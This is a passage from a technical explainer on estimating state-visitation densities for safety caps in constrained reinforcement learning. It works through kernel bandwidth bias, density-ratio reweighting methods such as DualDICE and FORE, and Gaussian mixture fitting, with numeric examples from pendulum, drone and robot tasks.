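The vehicle task could produce the same false alarm. A policy that recharges just before the battery reaches its minimum will store many states slightly above that minimum, and a KDE will spread some of their density below it. If the limit applies to the total share of visits in a region, the program can avoid this by counting the samples there, which correctly gives zero in the example with the physical stop.

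At a narrow peak, by contrast, the kernel estimate is too low. Suppose a motor stays close to one temperature, so that its density on a rescaled axis is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.1 increases the standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.112$ and lowers the peak from 7.98 to 3.57, about 45% of its true height. If the density is capped at 5, the true peak exceeds the cap by 60%, but the estimate is below it, so the multiplier falls.

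An even sharper peak would not trigger the penalty either. A one-dimensional Gaussian KDE can never exceed the height of a single bump that carries all the weight, $1/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$. At this bandwidth that maximum is 3.99, so the estimate would stay below a cap of 5 whatever the motor did. An engineer can check for this before training by comparing the cap with the maximum. A bandwidth of 0.01 would preserve 98% of the original peak but would make the estimate noisier.

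Automatic bandwidth rules do not remove the danger, because they usually minimise the error averaged over the whole space. Chen's tutorial counts it as an advantage that this average gives little weight to any small region, but a safety limit may concern exactly such a region. Silverman's rule of thumb, for example, sets the bandwidth to

$$h = 0.9\,\min\!\left(\hat\sigma,\ \frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.34}\right)n^{-1/5},$$

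where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the samples and IQR the distance between their quartiles. Let a motor spend 95% of its time around a temperature of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5% in a hot peak at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.01. For 2,000 samples the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.021. That suits the broad part of the distribution but lowers the hot peak from 2.0 to about 0.85, so a cap of 1.5 would look satisfied. Estimators with a variable bandwidth, which Chen also describes, could use narrower bumps at the hot peak.

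An upper confidence limit helps with rare states on a grid but is less reliable for a kernel density estimate (KDE). Chen warns that the usual confidence interval for a KDE accounts for noise but not bias. At the bandwidth with the lowest mean squared error, bias and noise are of similar size, so the interval contains the true density less often than its stated confidence level. A smaller bandwidth improves the coverage but makes the estimate noisier.

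### What the convergence theorem covers

Qin and colleagues prove that their loop tolerates imperfect training. If the policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable penalised objective in every round, the multipliers converge to within $\lambda\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$ of an optimal set, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\mu$ measures how strongly the objective curves. The expected reward is linear in the density and has no curvature, so the theorem applies only after the designer adds a regularising term.

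The proof assumes that the update in step 4 uses the exact density of the imperfect policy, so it has no term for the error in the kernel estimate. Qin and colleagues mention that accuracy guarantees for KDEs exist, but they do not include one in the theorem. A persistent bias in the estimate can therefore change where the loop settles. If the estimate at a capped state is always 45% of the true density, the loop can stop with the true density at 2.2 times the cap, even if every policy update is perfect.

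*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) accounts for the density error in its safety guarantee. It considers systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind, and requires that at every moment the system is in a safe region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is weaker than requiring the system to stay there for a whole run with that probability, since different runs can leave the region at different moments. The algorithm needs at least one control known to be safe and a way to return the system to its starting conditions.

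For each control it tries, the algorithm runs $Q$ independent trajectories and places a kernel on the state each of them has reached at a given time. This kernel oscillates and is negative in places, so the estimate resembles a KDE but is not always a valid density. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error at any state $x$, for any of the $N$ controls tried, satisfies

$$\max_{i\le N}\,\sup_x\,|\hat p_i(x) - p_i(x)| \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\log(4N/\delta)}\;\,Q^{-\frac{2\nu - D}{2D + 4\nu}}.$$

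Here $\nu$ measures the smoothness of the true density, roughly as the number of derivatives it has, and must exceed $D/2$. The constant $c$ does not depend on $N$, $Q$ or $\delta$, and the exponent holds up to an arbitrarily small correction. Smoothness can offset the effect of having many dimensions. With six variables, halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many trajectories when $\nu = 4$, but only about 10 times as many when $\nu = 12$.

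Because the bound holds at every state, the error in the probability of being safe is at most the density error times the volume of the safe region. For a position in a square with sides of 20, the volume is 400, so a density error of 0.0001 could shift the probability by 0.04. The algorithm then uses regression to predict the safety of untried controls. It accepts a control only if the prediction, minus a margin that includes the density error, is at least $1-\varepsilon$. An estimation error within the bound can make the algorithm reject a safe control but not accept an unsafe one.

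A density cap could use the same principle. If the density estimate is off by at most $e$ at every state, a policy whose estimated density stays below $d_{\max} - e$ satisfies the cap. The multiplier update would then compare $\hat d + e$ with the cap. A bound on the average error would not be enough, because the error at the capped state could still be large. The bound also assumes independent samples, and samples from a replay buffer are not independent. Keeping only the final state of each randomly ended run would give independent samples, but it would discard most of the data.

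The guarantee requires many trajectories in practice. Brogat-Motte and colleagues test the method on a simulated vehicle with two position and two velocity variables, over 1,000 iterations. For a density with $\nu = 7$, their condition would require about 250,000 trajectories per control if the unknown constant were 1. The experiment estimated safety from 200 simulated paths. Its good results support the method but do not confirm the guarantee at that sample size.

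The safety limit also left much of the control space unexplored. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities across 1,000 controls was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when the algorithm had no safety limit. Most of that error probably comes from underestimating safety, because this type of regression predicts values near zero far from its data. The algorithm rules out controls with a predicted safety of zero.

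### Limits that apply only under a condition

*Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DCRL as a baseline for limits of the form "if A, then B". In one task, a drone sprays pesticide at a constant rate, so the time it spends over a region determines the dose. If region 2 receives more than 300 units, region 3 must receive at least 800. The drone can comply either by keeping region 2 at or below 300 units or by giving region 3 at least 800.

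DCRL cannot express this "or", so Zhang and colleagues ran it in two versions, one that tries to prevent the condition from arising and one that always enforces the consequence. Their method, SCRL, keeps a penalty for each option. While both options carry a penalty, it applies one of them at random, favouring the one with the smaller penalty.

The experiments covered farm spraying and the distribution of medical supplies in Beijing. The "situational" tasks have a condition like the one above, and the "priority" tasks require an equal distribution if the regions' minimum needs cannot be met. The table gives the average violation over 10 runs.

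| Task | DCRL, preventing the condition | DCRL, enforcing the consequence | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, situational | 0.0 | 10.15 | 0.0 |
| Medical, priority | 32.15 | 7.95 | 0.0 |
| Farm, situational | 3.52 | 4.69 | 0.01 |
| Farm, priority | 0.0 | 3.88 | 0.0 |

DCRL avoided all violations in two of the eight cases. The situational farm task is the most revealing, because each version had to enforce only one ordinary limit on one region. Meeting that limit would have satisfied the whole condition, so some runs of each version must have missed its limit. Density estimation is an unlikely cause, since the program only had to measure the time spent in a region, and SCRL estimates density in the same way. The multiplier updates or their settings seem more likely.

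SCRL sometimes gave up reward to comply. On the situational farm task, its average reward was -45.4, against -13.7 for the first version of DCRL, which violated the condition in some runs. On the priority farm task, where both complied, SCRL earned -9.5 and DCRL -31.3. On another farm task, which had four ways to comply, two of the four DCRL versions had no violations and earned -16.7 and -48.3, while SCRL complied and earned -11.8. A user of DCRL would have had to guess in advance which of the four options to enforce.

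## Kernel estimates from the latest 5,000 states of a pendulum

DCRL collects fresh experience with the current policy before every density estimate. In their pendulum experiment, De Cooman and Suykens save the time this takes by fitting a kernel density estimator to the 5,000 states the agent visited most recently. The length of this window determines how noisy the estimate is and how far it lags behind the policy.

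### A cap on one side of the swing

The agent applies a torque to a pendulum and has to swing it up and balance it. The state consists of the angle $\theta$, measured from the upright position, and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The agent observes the angle as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Its reward decreases as the pendulum gets further from upright and, to a lesser degree, as speed and torque increase.

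De Cooman and Suykens impose $d(s) \le \epsilon$ on every state in the upper right quadrant, so the agent should swing up on the left. They also limit the average of $\dot\theta^2$ to discourage high speeds, which needs no density estimate because the limit is on an average. Training lasts 50,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and uses the version of DualCRL with an explicit policy. A bonus for random actions encourages exploration and fades during training.

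The evaluation ran each of 10 independently trained models for 4 episodes of 200 steps and fitted a KDE to the resulting 8,000 states. The agents swing up and balance mostly on the left and avoid the highest speeds. They use the lower right quadrant to gain momentum and enter the upper right quadrant while balancing. The reward and the speed limit are symmetric between left and right, so the preference for the left is good evidence that the cap works. But the density plot pools all ten models, so a single model that violated the cap would be hard to spot.

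### Why some visits remain

De Cooman and Suykens attribute the remaining visits to random starts, which can put the pendulum in the capped quadrant before the agent has acted. By the recursive equation for the density, no policy can push $d(s)$ below $(1-\gamma)\,\iota(s)$. Suppose the starting angle is uniform, so a quarter of episodes begin in the quadrant, and the agent needs ten steps to leave. Even if it never returns, the quadrant's density is

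$$0.25\,(1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 0.024.$$

If the cap allows less than this unavoidable minimum, a designer could raise it or change the starting positions.

The problem is larger than it appears in the stored states. In episodes of 200 steps, ten steps in a quarter of the episodes make up 1.25% of the data, which is about half their discounted density.

Smoothing may explain some of the other visits in the plot, because the upright position lies on the edge of the capped quadrant. If an agent balances 0.05 radians to the left, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 radians puts 31% of its weight on the right. During training, the same smoothing would penalise an agent for balancing on the permitted side.

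### How long the window should be

If training episodes also last 200 steps, the window holds 25 of them. With uniform starting angles, an average of 6.25 episodes start in the capped quadrant, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the contribution of these starts varies by about a third between windows. A window of 1,000 steps holds five episodes, and 24% of such windows contain no start in the quadrant.

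A longer window gives a less noisy estimate but includes states from older policies. The replay buffer in this experiment holds 50,000 transitions, as many as the run has steps, so it never discards anything. At the end of training, half of its states would come from the first 25,000 steps.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the share of time an agent spends in the quadrant changes by $r$ per step, and the average over a window of $W$ steps has a variance of $c/W$. The average lags behind the current share by about $rW/2$, so its mean squared error is

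$$\frac{r^2W^2}{4} + \frac{c}{W}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad W = \left(\frac{2c}{r^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the share falls from 0.25 to 0.05 over 20,000 steps and varies by 0.1 between episodes under a fixed policy, then $r = 0.00001$, $c = 2$, and the best window is about 3,400 steps.

| Window (steps) | Lag | Typical noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
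| 3,400 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

With these made-up numbers, a window of 5,000 steps is reasonable. If the policy changed ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 16,000 steps, so a fixed window is probably too long early in training and too short later.

### Why the density model should learn faster than the policy

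The same lag explains the paper's advice to update the density model faster than the policy. Otherwise the agent adapts to an outdated penalty and may alternate between violating the cap and avoiding the state more than necessary.

On the cliff grid, the density table and the policy have the same learning rate, but the table updates every step and the policy every second step. A KDE has no learning rate, so its window size determines how quickly it adapts. The average state in a full window is 2,500 steps old, and the pendulum policy also updates every second step, so the estimate is about 1,250 policy updates behind. The estimate adapts fast enough only if those updates barely change the agent's behaviour. The penalties update every tenth step, but they still update 500 times before the window has replaced all its states.

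### Sampling from the whole buffer

Old data is more useful for exploration. In *Goal Exploration via Adaptive Skill Distribution for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2024) study agents that learn to reach many goals, such as positions in a maze. They aim to maximise the entropy of the goals reached so far, a measure of how spread out those goals are. A goal counts as explored whichever policy reached it, so the overall objective includes all earlier experience.

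The method works on this objective by spreading out the goals in a short stretch of recent steps. This raises a lower bound on the overall entropy, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. But the recent stretch has little weight, since 50 steps make up only 0.001% of a buffer of 5 million. The paper's formula gives this small weight to the older data instead, apparently by mistake.

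Querying a KDE fitted to 5 million goals would be slow, because each query sums a kernel over every goal. A program could instead draw 10,000 goals at random, rescale their coordinates to a common range and use a bandwidth of 0.1. Each query would then need a five-hundredth of the computation. The draws would come from many episodes, so they would be much closer to independent than 5,000 consecutive states.

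Only about ten of those draws would come from the latest 5,000 steps, so the estimate would hardly change when the policy changes. Such an estimate suits exploration or a familiarity floor, but not a density cap. The sample can also contain no states from rare regions.

Rescaling matters for the pendulum too, because velocity covers a wider range than the sine or cosine of the angle. A single bandwidth could blur the angle while leaving the velocity estimate noisy. Rescaling also changes the units of the density, so the cap must be converted too.

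### Angles that wrap round

The angles 179° and -179° are two degrees apart, but an ordinary kernel on $\theta$ treats them as 358 degrees apart. If a pendulum often hangs close to straight down, where the angle jumps between 180° and -180°, the estimate there is only about half the true density, because kernels centred on one side of the jump add no density on the other. The capped quadrant is far from this jump, but if the program measured angles from the hanging position, the jump would be at the top, on the edge of the quadrant. Adding copies of each kernel one full turn to either side solves the problem.

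The observed coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \dot\theta)$ have no cut, but they introduce another error. Since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, all states lie on the surface of a cylinder, while a three-dimensional kernel also spreads weight inside and outside it. For two angles that differ by $\Delta$, the angular part of a Gaussian kernel is

$$K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-\cos\Delta}{h^2}\right).$$

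A correct kernel would integrate to 1 around the circle. For small bandwidths, this one integrates to about $1/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 4.0 at $h = 0.1$ and 8.0 at $h = 0.05$, so halving the bandwidth doubles the estimate even if the data stay the same. If the cap is stated per radian and the bandwidth is 0.1, a policy at half the permitted density would appear to be at twice the cap. Above a bandwidth of about 0.4, the integral drops below 1, and the estimate can be under the cap when the true density is over it.

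Dividing the kernel by its integral corrects the scale and gives the von Mises kernel, a standard choice for circular data. This kernel also handles the wrap-around correctly.

### Reweighting old data instead of discarding it

Using the latest 5,000 states from a full buffer of 50,000 amounts to giving those states a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. A more precise weight for each stored state-action pair is the density ratio

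$$w(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{b(s,a)},$$

where $p$ is the visitation density of the current policy and $b$ the distribution of pairs in the buffer. A KDE can use all $n$ stored states by scaling each bump:

$$\hat d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i,a_i)\,K_h(s-s_i).$$

In the warehouse example with a half-outdated buffer, the bay made up a sixth of the stored states but had a true density of a quarter. An average weight of 1.5 on the bay and 0.9 on the aisle corrects both shares. Because $p$ includes the discount and the buffer does not, the weights also correct for that difference.

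*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives an idea of how many trajectories reusing data can save. Its method corrects for the old policies with a regression that works backwards through time. To halve the gap to the best policy, the paper's guarantee requires 4 times as many trajectories with reuse and 16 times as many with fresh data for every policy. The guarantee with reuse holds up to an additional error that depends on the type of policy, and both guarantees assume known features that describe the environment's transitions.

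Estimating $p$ and $b$ separately and dividing them would defeat the purpose, since $p$ is the unknown density. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, estimate the ratio directly. They start from the fact that the function $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[x(s,a)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[x(s,a)\right]$$

is exactly $w$. For each pair, the expression is $\tfrac12 b x^2 - p x$, which is smallest at $x = p/b$. The second average still requires samples from $p$. To avoid this, Nachum and colleagues write $x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where $\nu$ is a new function to learn and $a'$ an action that the current policy would take in the next state $s'$. When they sum over time, the term for each later step cancels against the one before it. Only the start remains:

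$$\mathbb{E}_p[x(s,a)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The program can therefore fit $\nu$ from stored transitions and starting states, and the fitted $x$ is the ratio. But the objective squares an average over next states, and each stored transition contains only one next state. DualDICE solves this problem by training a second function against $\nu$. This second function equals $w$ at the optimum.

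In tests with neural networks on two control tasks, DualDICE estimated a policy's average reward well. An earlier method was unstable and learned nothing useful on the robot-arm task. DualDICE was more accurate when the behaviour policy resembled the policy being evaluated. An accurate average reward does not guarantee accurate densities, because density errors at different states can cancel.

The method of van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, called FORE, does not need the second function. It applies the recursive equation for the density to the weights:

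1. Give every stored pair a weight of 1.
2. For each stored transition, draw an action from the current policy in the next state, and transfer the pair's weight to this new pair.
3. Mix the new pairs with starting pairs, in proportions $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.
4. Fit new weights under which the buffer resembles this mixture as closely as possible, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.
5. Repeat from step 2.

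If the fit were exact, each round would reduce the divergence from the true density to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 459 rounds. A learning agent cannot practically run that many rounds after every policy update, but it could start from its previous weights. Van der Laan and Kallus allow the weights to change after only a few gradient steps.

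On a simulated task with a known ratio, FORE had a smaller ratio error than DualDICE at every sample size from 500 to 10,000 transitions. With 10,000 transitions, FORE's typical error in average reward was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for DualDICE. A third method had a larger ratio error than FORE but estimated the reward better, with an error of 0.32. For a density cap, the ratio error is more relevant than the reward error.

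### What the ratio methods need from the buffer

Both methods need transitions with next states, a sample of starting states, and the ability to draw actions from the current policy. Both work without a record of which policies collected the data. A standard buffer does not mark which states began an episode, so the program must store the starting states separately.

The buffer must also cover every state-action pair that the current policy visits, because no weight can recover a visit to a pair missing from the data. DualDICE also assumes that the ratio stays below some fixed number, because a few very large weights would dominate the estimate. FORE's main guarantee requires the ratio to be positive wherever there is data. A strict cap can violate this requirement, since a policy that obeys the cap may never visit states that older policies entered often. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest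 restricting the data to the region the policy can visit, if that region is known. They also warn that the ratio may be hard to estimate for nearly deterministic policies and in high dimensions.

FORE has a variant for incomplete data that counts visits only until the policy reaches its first uncovered pair. In tests with missing data and 10,000 transitions, the variant's median ratio error was 0.03, against 1.15 for ordinary FORE, with both measured against this truncated density. The variant can only underestimate how often the policy visits a region, so it could make a policy appear to satisfy a cap that it exceeds. But it also estimates the total density lost by stopping early, and adding this amount gives an upper bound. If the pendulum's capped quadrant has an estimated share of 0.01 and the lost density is 0.03, the true share could be as high as 0.04, so the program should not treat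 a cap of 0.02 as satisfied.

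## Gaussian mixtures fitted to stored robot trajectories

A kernel estimator keeps every sample, so each query on 5,000 stored states sums 5,000 kernels. A Gaussian mixture represents the same states with a few Gaussians, each with its own position, width and weight. Zhao and Tresp (2019), in *Curiosity-Driven Experience Prioritization via Density Estimation*, used a mixture to find the rare trajectories in a simulated robot's replay buffer and replay them more often. Their system uses the density only to choose training data and imposes no safety limit, so its results don't show that a mixture is accurate enough for a density cap.

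With $K$ components, the estimated density is

$$\hat d(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The mean $\mu_k$ sets the centre of each Gaussian and the covariance $\Sigma_k$ its width and tilt. Separate widths help with data like the motor temperatures, where a single bandwidth suited the broad main group but flattened the narrow hot peak. Two well-fitted Gaussians would reproduce both parts.

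### Expectation-maximisation on five points

If a program knew which component produced each sample, it could simply fit one Gaussian to each group. As scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, a software library's user guide, explains, expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around the missing labels by alternating between estimating them and refitting the Gaussians. In one dimension, with $n$ samples, the steps are:

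1. Choose starting weights, means and variances, for example by clustering the samples.
2. For each sample $x_i$, compute the share of its density that comes from component $k$, called the component's responsibility:
$$r_{ik} = \frac{w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}.$$
3. Add up the responsibilities, $n_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$, and update the parameters:
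$$w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}x_i, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}(x_i-\mu_k)^2.$$
4. Repeat from step 2 until the density loss stops falling.

Take the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, and start with two components of weight 0.5 and variance 4. Component A has its mean at 2 and component B at 8. Step 2 gives these responsibilities:

| Point | Component A | Component B |
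|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Component A's responsibilities add up to 2.82, so its new weight is 0.56. Its mean moves to 2.26 and its variance shrinks to 1.63. Component B now has a weight of 0.44, a mean of 8.08 and a variance of 2.02. The density loss falls from 2.41 to 2.21.

A round of EM can't raise the loss, but the algorithm may converge to a local optimum, so practitioners commonly run it from several starting points and keep the best fit. A program can restore the discount by multiplying each responsibility in step 3 by $\gamma^t$ and dividing by the sum of the $\gamma^t$ factors instead of $n$.

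### Replaying rare trajectories

Zhao and Tresp worked on tasks in which a robot must move an object to a target position or orientation. Early in training the object mostly stays near its starting point, so the buffer fills with similar outcomes. They call the object's actual states achieved goals. Each achieved goal has seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation. Joining an episode's achieved goals end to end gives one vector per trajectory.

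After every epoch (a fixed number of episodes), the program refits the mixture to the whole buffer and updates the stored density of each trajectory. It then ranks the trajectories from the most common, with rank 0, to the rarest, and replays each with a probability proportional to its rank. With five trajectories, the probabilities are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. In a large buffer, the program replays the rarest trajectory about twice as often as the average one.

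Only the order of the densities matters here, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing, whereas a density cap depends on their actual values. The mixture also estimates the density of whole trajectories, not the visitation density. Two trajectories that pass through the same states at different times can be far apart as vectors, so a rare trajectory may consist entirely of common states.

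The long vectors make the mixture hard to fit. *Randomized Transport Maps for Model-Free Policy-Gradient Mean-Field Control* describes a population of agents with a mixture, and this 2026 paper counts the free parameters as

$$(K-1) + Kd + K\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

in $d$ dimensions. For five components and a single achieved goal, that is 179. For 50 achieved goals in a row, it is 308,879. Restricting each covariance to its diagonal would reduce the number to 3,504, but it would ignore the close link between one position and the next within each component. Zhao and Tresp do not report how many components they used. They chose a variational version of the mixture that can switch off unneeded components.

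### Gains and computing time

The experiments covered three robot arm tasks and three robot hand tasks. All runs used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm for continuous actions. Runs on the hand tasks also used Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which relabels a failed attempt as if its outcome had been the target. The table gives averages over five random seeds after 200 epochs. The last column shows the ratio of the samples the baseline needed to reach a given success rate to the samples needed with density-based replay.

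| Task | Success, baseline | Success, density replay | Hours, baseline | Hours, density replay | Sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 99.90% | 99.96% | 5.52 | 6.76 | 2.44 |
| Pick and place | 39.34% | 76.02% | 5.61 | 6.92 | 2.84 |
| Slide | 75.67% | 76.77% | 5.47 | 6.66 | 0.92 |
| Egg | 76.19% | 81.30% | 7.33 | 17.00 | 1.37 |
| Block | 20.32% | 25.00% | 8.47 | 19.88 | 1.28 |
| Pen | 27.28% | 31.88% | 7.55 | 25.36 | 2.87 |

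Zhao and Tresp report an average gain of 9.15 percentage points and a largest gain of 39.34, but 39.34 is the baseline's success rate on pick and place. The largest gain is 36.68 points, which lowers the average to 8.7. Without pick and place, the average is 3.1.

The pick-and-place baseline was also weak. Zhao's thesis, which reprints the paper, includes a separate experiment in which HER without a density model reached 93.78% on this task after 50 epochs. It also tests a rule that favours trajectories in which the object gains more energy. On the hand tasks, this rule reached 80.42% for the egg, 25.63% for the block and 31.69% for the pen, almost the same as density-based replay, in about the baseline's training time. The gains on these tasks may therefore come from favouring unusual movements, which doesn't require a density model.

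Prioritised Experience Replay, an older method that favours transitions with large prediction errors, took about 26 to 31 hours on the arm tasks and 80 on the hand tasks. Density-based replay was much faster because it updates its priorities only once per epoch. But it still took 2.3 to 3.4 times as long as the baseline on the hand tasks, which roughly cancels or outweighs the benefit of needing fewer samples. It makes more sense on a real robot, where samples are harder to collect.

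Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019), in *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of density in a new training objective, which multiplies each trajectory's return by $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the trajectory's probability in the buffer. Because this factor has no upper limit, they replace it with $1-p$ and sample trajectories in proportion to $p(1-p)$. They prove that this never lowers the entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

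In a large buffer, every $p$ is tiny, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and the change would be negligible. The program again uses ranks, which have a much stronger effect. The paper also presents the new objective as a lower bound on the old one, but the proof requires positive returns. The rewards in these tasks are -1 and 0, and the inequality reverses for negative returns. The results table is identical to the one in the earlier paper, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence. This system doesn't impose a safety limit either.

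### Gradient training when the buffer keeps changing

Standard EM goes through the whole data set in every round. That is acceptable once per epoch, but a density cap may need an updated estimate every few steps. The alternative is to take small gradient steps on the density loss, using a batch of recent states each time. In one dimension, the gradient for a mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_k} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[r_k(s)\,\frac{s-\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}\right],$$

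where $r_k(s)$ is the same responsibility as in EM. On the five points above, one step with a learning rate of 1 moves component A's mean from 2 to 2.04, while EM moves it straight to 2.26. To keep the parameters valid, a program can learn the logarithm of each standard deviation and compute the weights with a softmax, a function that turns any numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

The learning rate determines how quickly old behaviour loses its influence on the estimate, much like the window length of a kernel estimate. Gradient training can also leave components stuck far from the current data. Their responsibilities are near zero, so their means and widths hardly change even if the agent has started visiting a region with no component of its own. The nearest component then widens to cover the new region. An occasional EM fit from new starting points would fix this.

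### Fitting errors and density caps

When the variances are free, the maximum-likelihood loss has no minimum, so EM can collapse a component onto a single sample. Suppose component B sits exactly on the point 9 with a weight of 0.2, while component A covers the other four points. Each time B's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the density at 9 rises about tenfold and the loss falls by about $\ln(10)/5 \approx 0.46$. The scikit-learn documentation warns that this can happen when a component has too few points.

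At a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimate at 9 is about 80. With a cap of 1, a single visit would then lead the update rule of Qin and colleagues to raise the multiplier there by 79 times the step size. DualCRL would change the multiplier less, since its bracket never drops below -1. Just beside the spike, at 9.01, component B contributes almost nothing, so the estimate may be too low and a violation there could be missed.

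The usual remedy is a variance floor, a minimum width for every component. The floor must be narrower than any peak the cap is meant to detect. The motor's hot peak held 5% of the data and had a standard deviation of 0.01. A minimum standard deviation of 0.1 would limit that component to a height of 0.2, below both the true 2.0 and the cap of 1.5. A minimum of 0.001 would leave the peak intact and still prevent any component from collapsing completely.

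Too few components cause the opposite problem. Suppose a robot spends half its time around position 0.2 and half around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each case. A single Gaussian fitted to these data peaks at 0.5, between the two positions, where the robot never stops.

| Position | True density | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 3.99 | 0.81 |

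With a cap of 1 everywhere, the program would penalise the empty middle and miss a fourfold violation on both sides. A familiarity floor of 1 would be more dangerous, because it would let the robot into the middle, where it has no data, and keep it out of the regions where it does.

Held-out likelihood is a practical way to choose the number of components. The program fits mixtures of different sizes to part of the data and keeps the one with the lowest density loss on the rest. It should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring states from one episode are so similar that a model with too many components would still score well. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs no held-out data and instead penalises each extra parameter. According to the scikit-learn documentation, BIC finds the true number of components only with a lot of independent data that really come from a Gaussian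 mixture, which a replay buffer rarely provides. Both criteria average over all the data, so they can favour a model that fits a rare hazard badly. The fitted share of visits in each capped region is therefore worth checking against a direct count.

The variational mixture that Zhao and Tresp used partly automates the choice of how many components to use. It places a Dirichlet prior on the weights, which is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. When the prior's concentration parameter is low, it favours a few large components. At a concentration of 0.01, a component whose responsibilities add up to 0.5 is treated in the next round as if its total were 0.15, while a total of 100 is treated as 99.5. Small components therefore tend to shrink each round until their weights are almost zero. Priors on the covariances also prevent collapse.

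This can remove the component that matters for a density cap. If a hazard appears in only a few samples, a broad neighbouring component may absorb them and flatten the peak. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a related version with a Dirichlet process prior may also fit a single component when data are scarce. A designer could raise the concentration parameter or fit a separate mixture to the states near the hazard.

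Gaussian tails add density in places the agent can't reach. In the earlier example of a uniform variable with a physical stop at 1, a single fitted Gaussian puts 4.2% of its probability beyond the stop, about as much as the kernel estimate did, and would raise the same false alarm. Unlike with the kernel estimate, more data does not help if the number of components is fixed. The program can cut the density off at the stop and rescale the rest, or fit the mixture to a transformed variable that has no boundary.

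Farther out, the tails are often too thin. Five standard deviations from the centre of a single Gaussian, the density is about 0.000004 of its peak. With a peak of 1 and a cap of 0.01, DualCRL's bracketed term is about 2,700 at that distance, so the penalty drops sharply if the agent visits such a state. More components or a broad background component would reduce this risk.

### Mixtures in recent work

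Some newer methods for replaying rare states use other density models, such as the normalising flow in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Mixtures remain common in control engineering, where they often describe a distribution the designer wants to reach. *Nonlinear Stochastic Density Steering via Gaussian Mixture Schrodinger Bridges and Multiple Linearizations* (2026) computes a controller for each pair of starting and target components and blends the controllers. *Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (2025) gives each component its own controller and picks one at random, using the responsibilities from EM as probabilities.

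Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, use a Gaussian mixture to check whether a humanoid robot that restocks supermarket shelves is in a familiar state. They fit the mixture to the robot's training states, as encoded by its control network. A mixture suits this better than a single Gaussian, which would flag valid alternative ways of doing the task as anomalies. They score a new state by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component, which measures distance relative to that component's spread.

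This score ignores the weights, so it can disagree with a density threshold. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second, far away, has a weight of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. A state at the centre of the second component has a distance of zero, so the score rates it as familiar as possible, but its density is only a thousandth of the density at the main peak.

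Errors in the tails could also mislead an agent that earns reward for visiting rare states. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) train an agent to spread its visits as widely as possible under constraints such as a maximum average cost or a visitation density close to that of a reference policy. In continuous tasks, they estimate the density by maximum likelihood.

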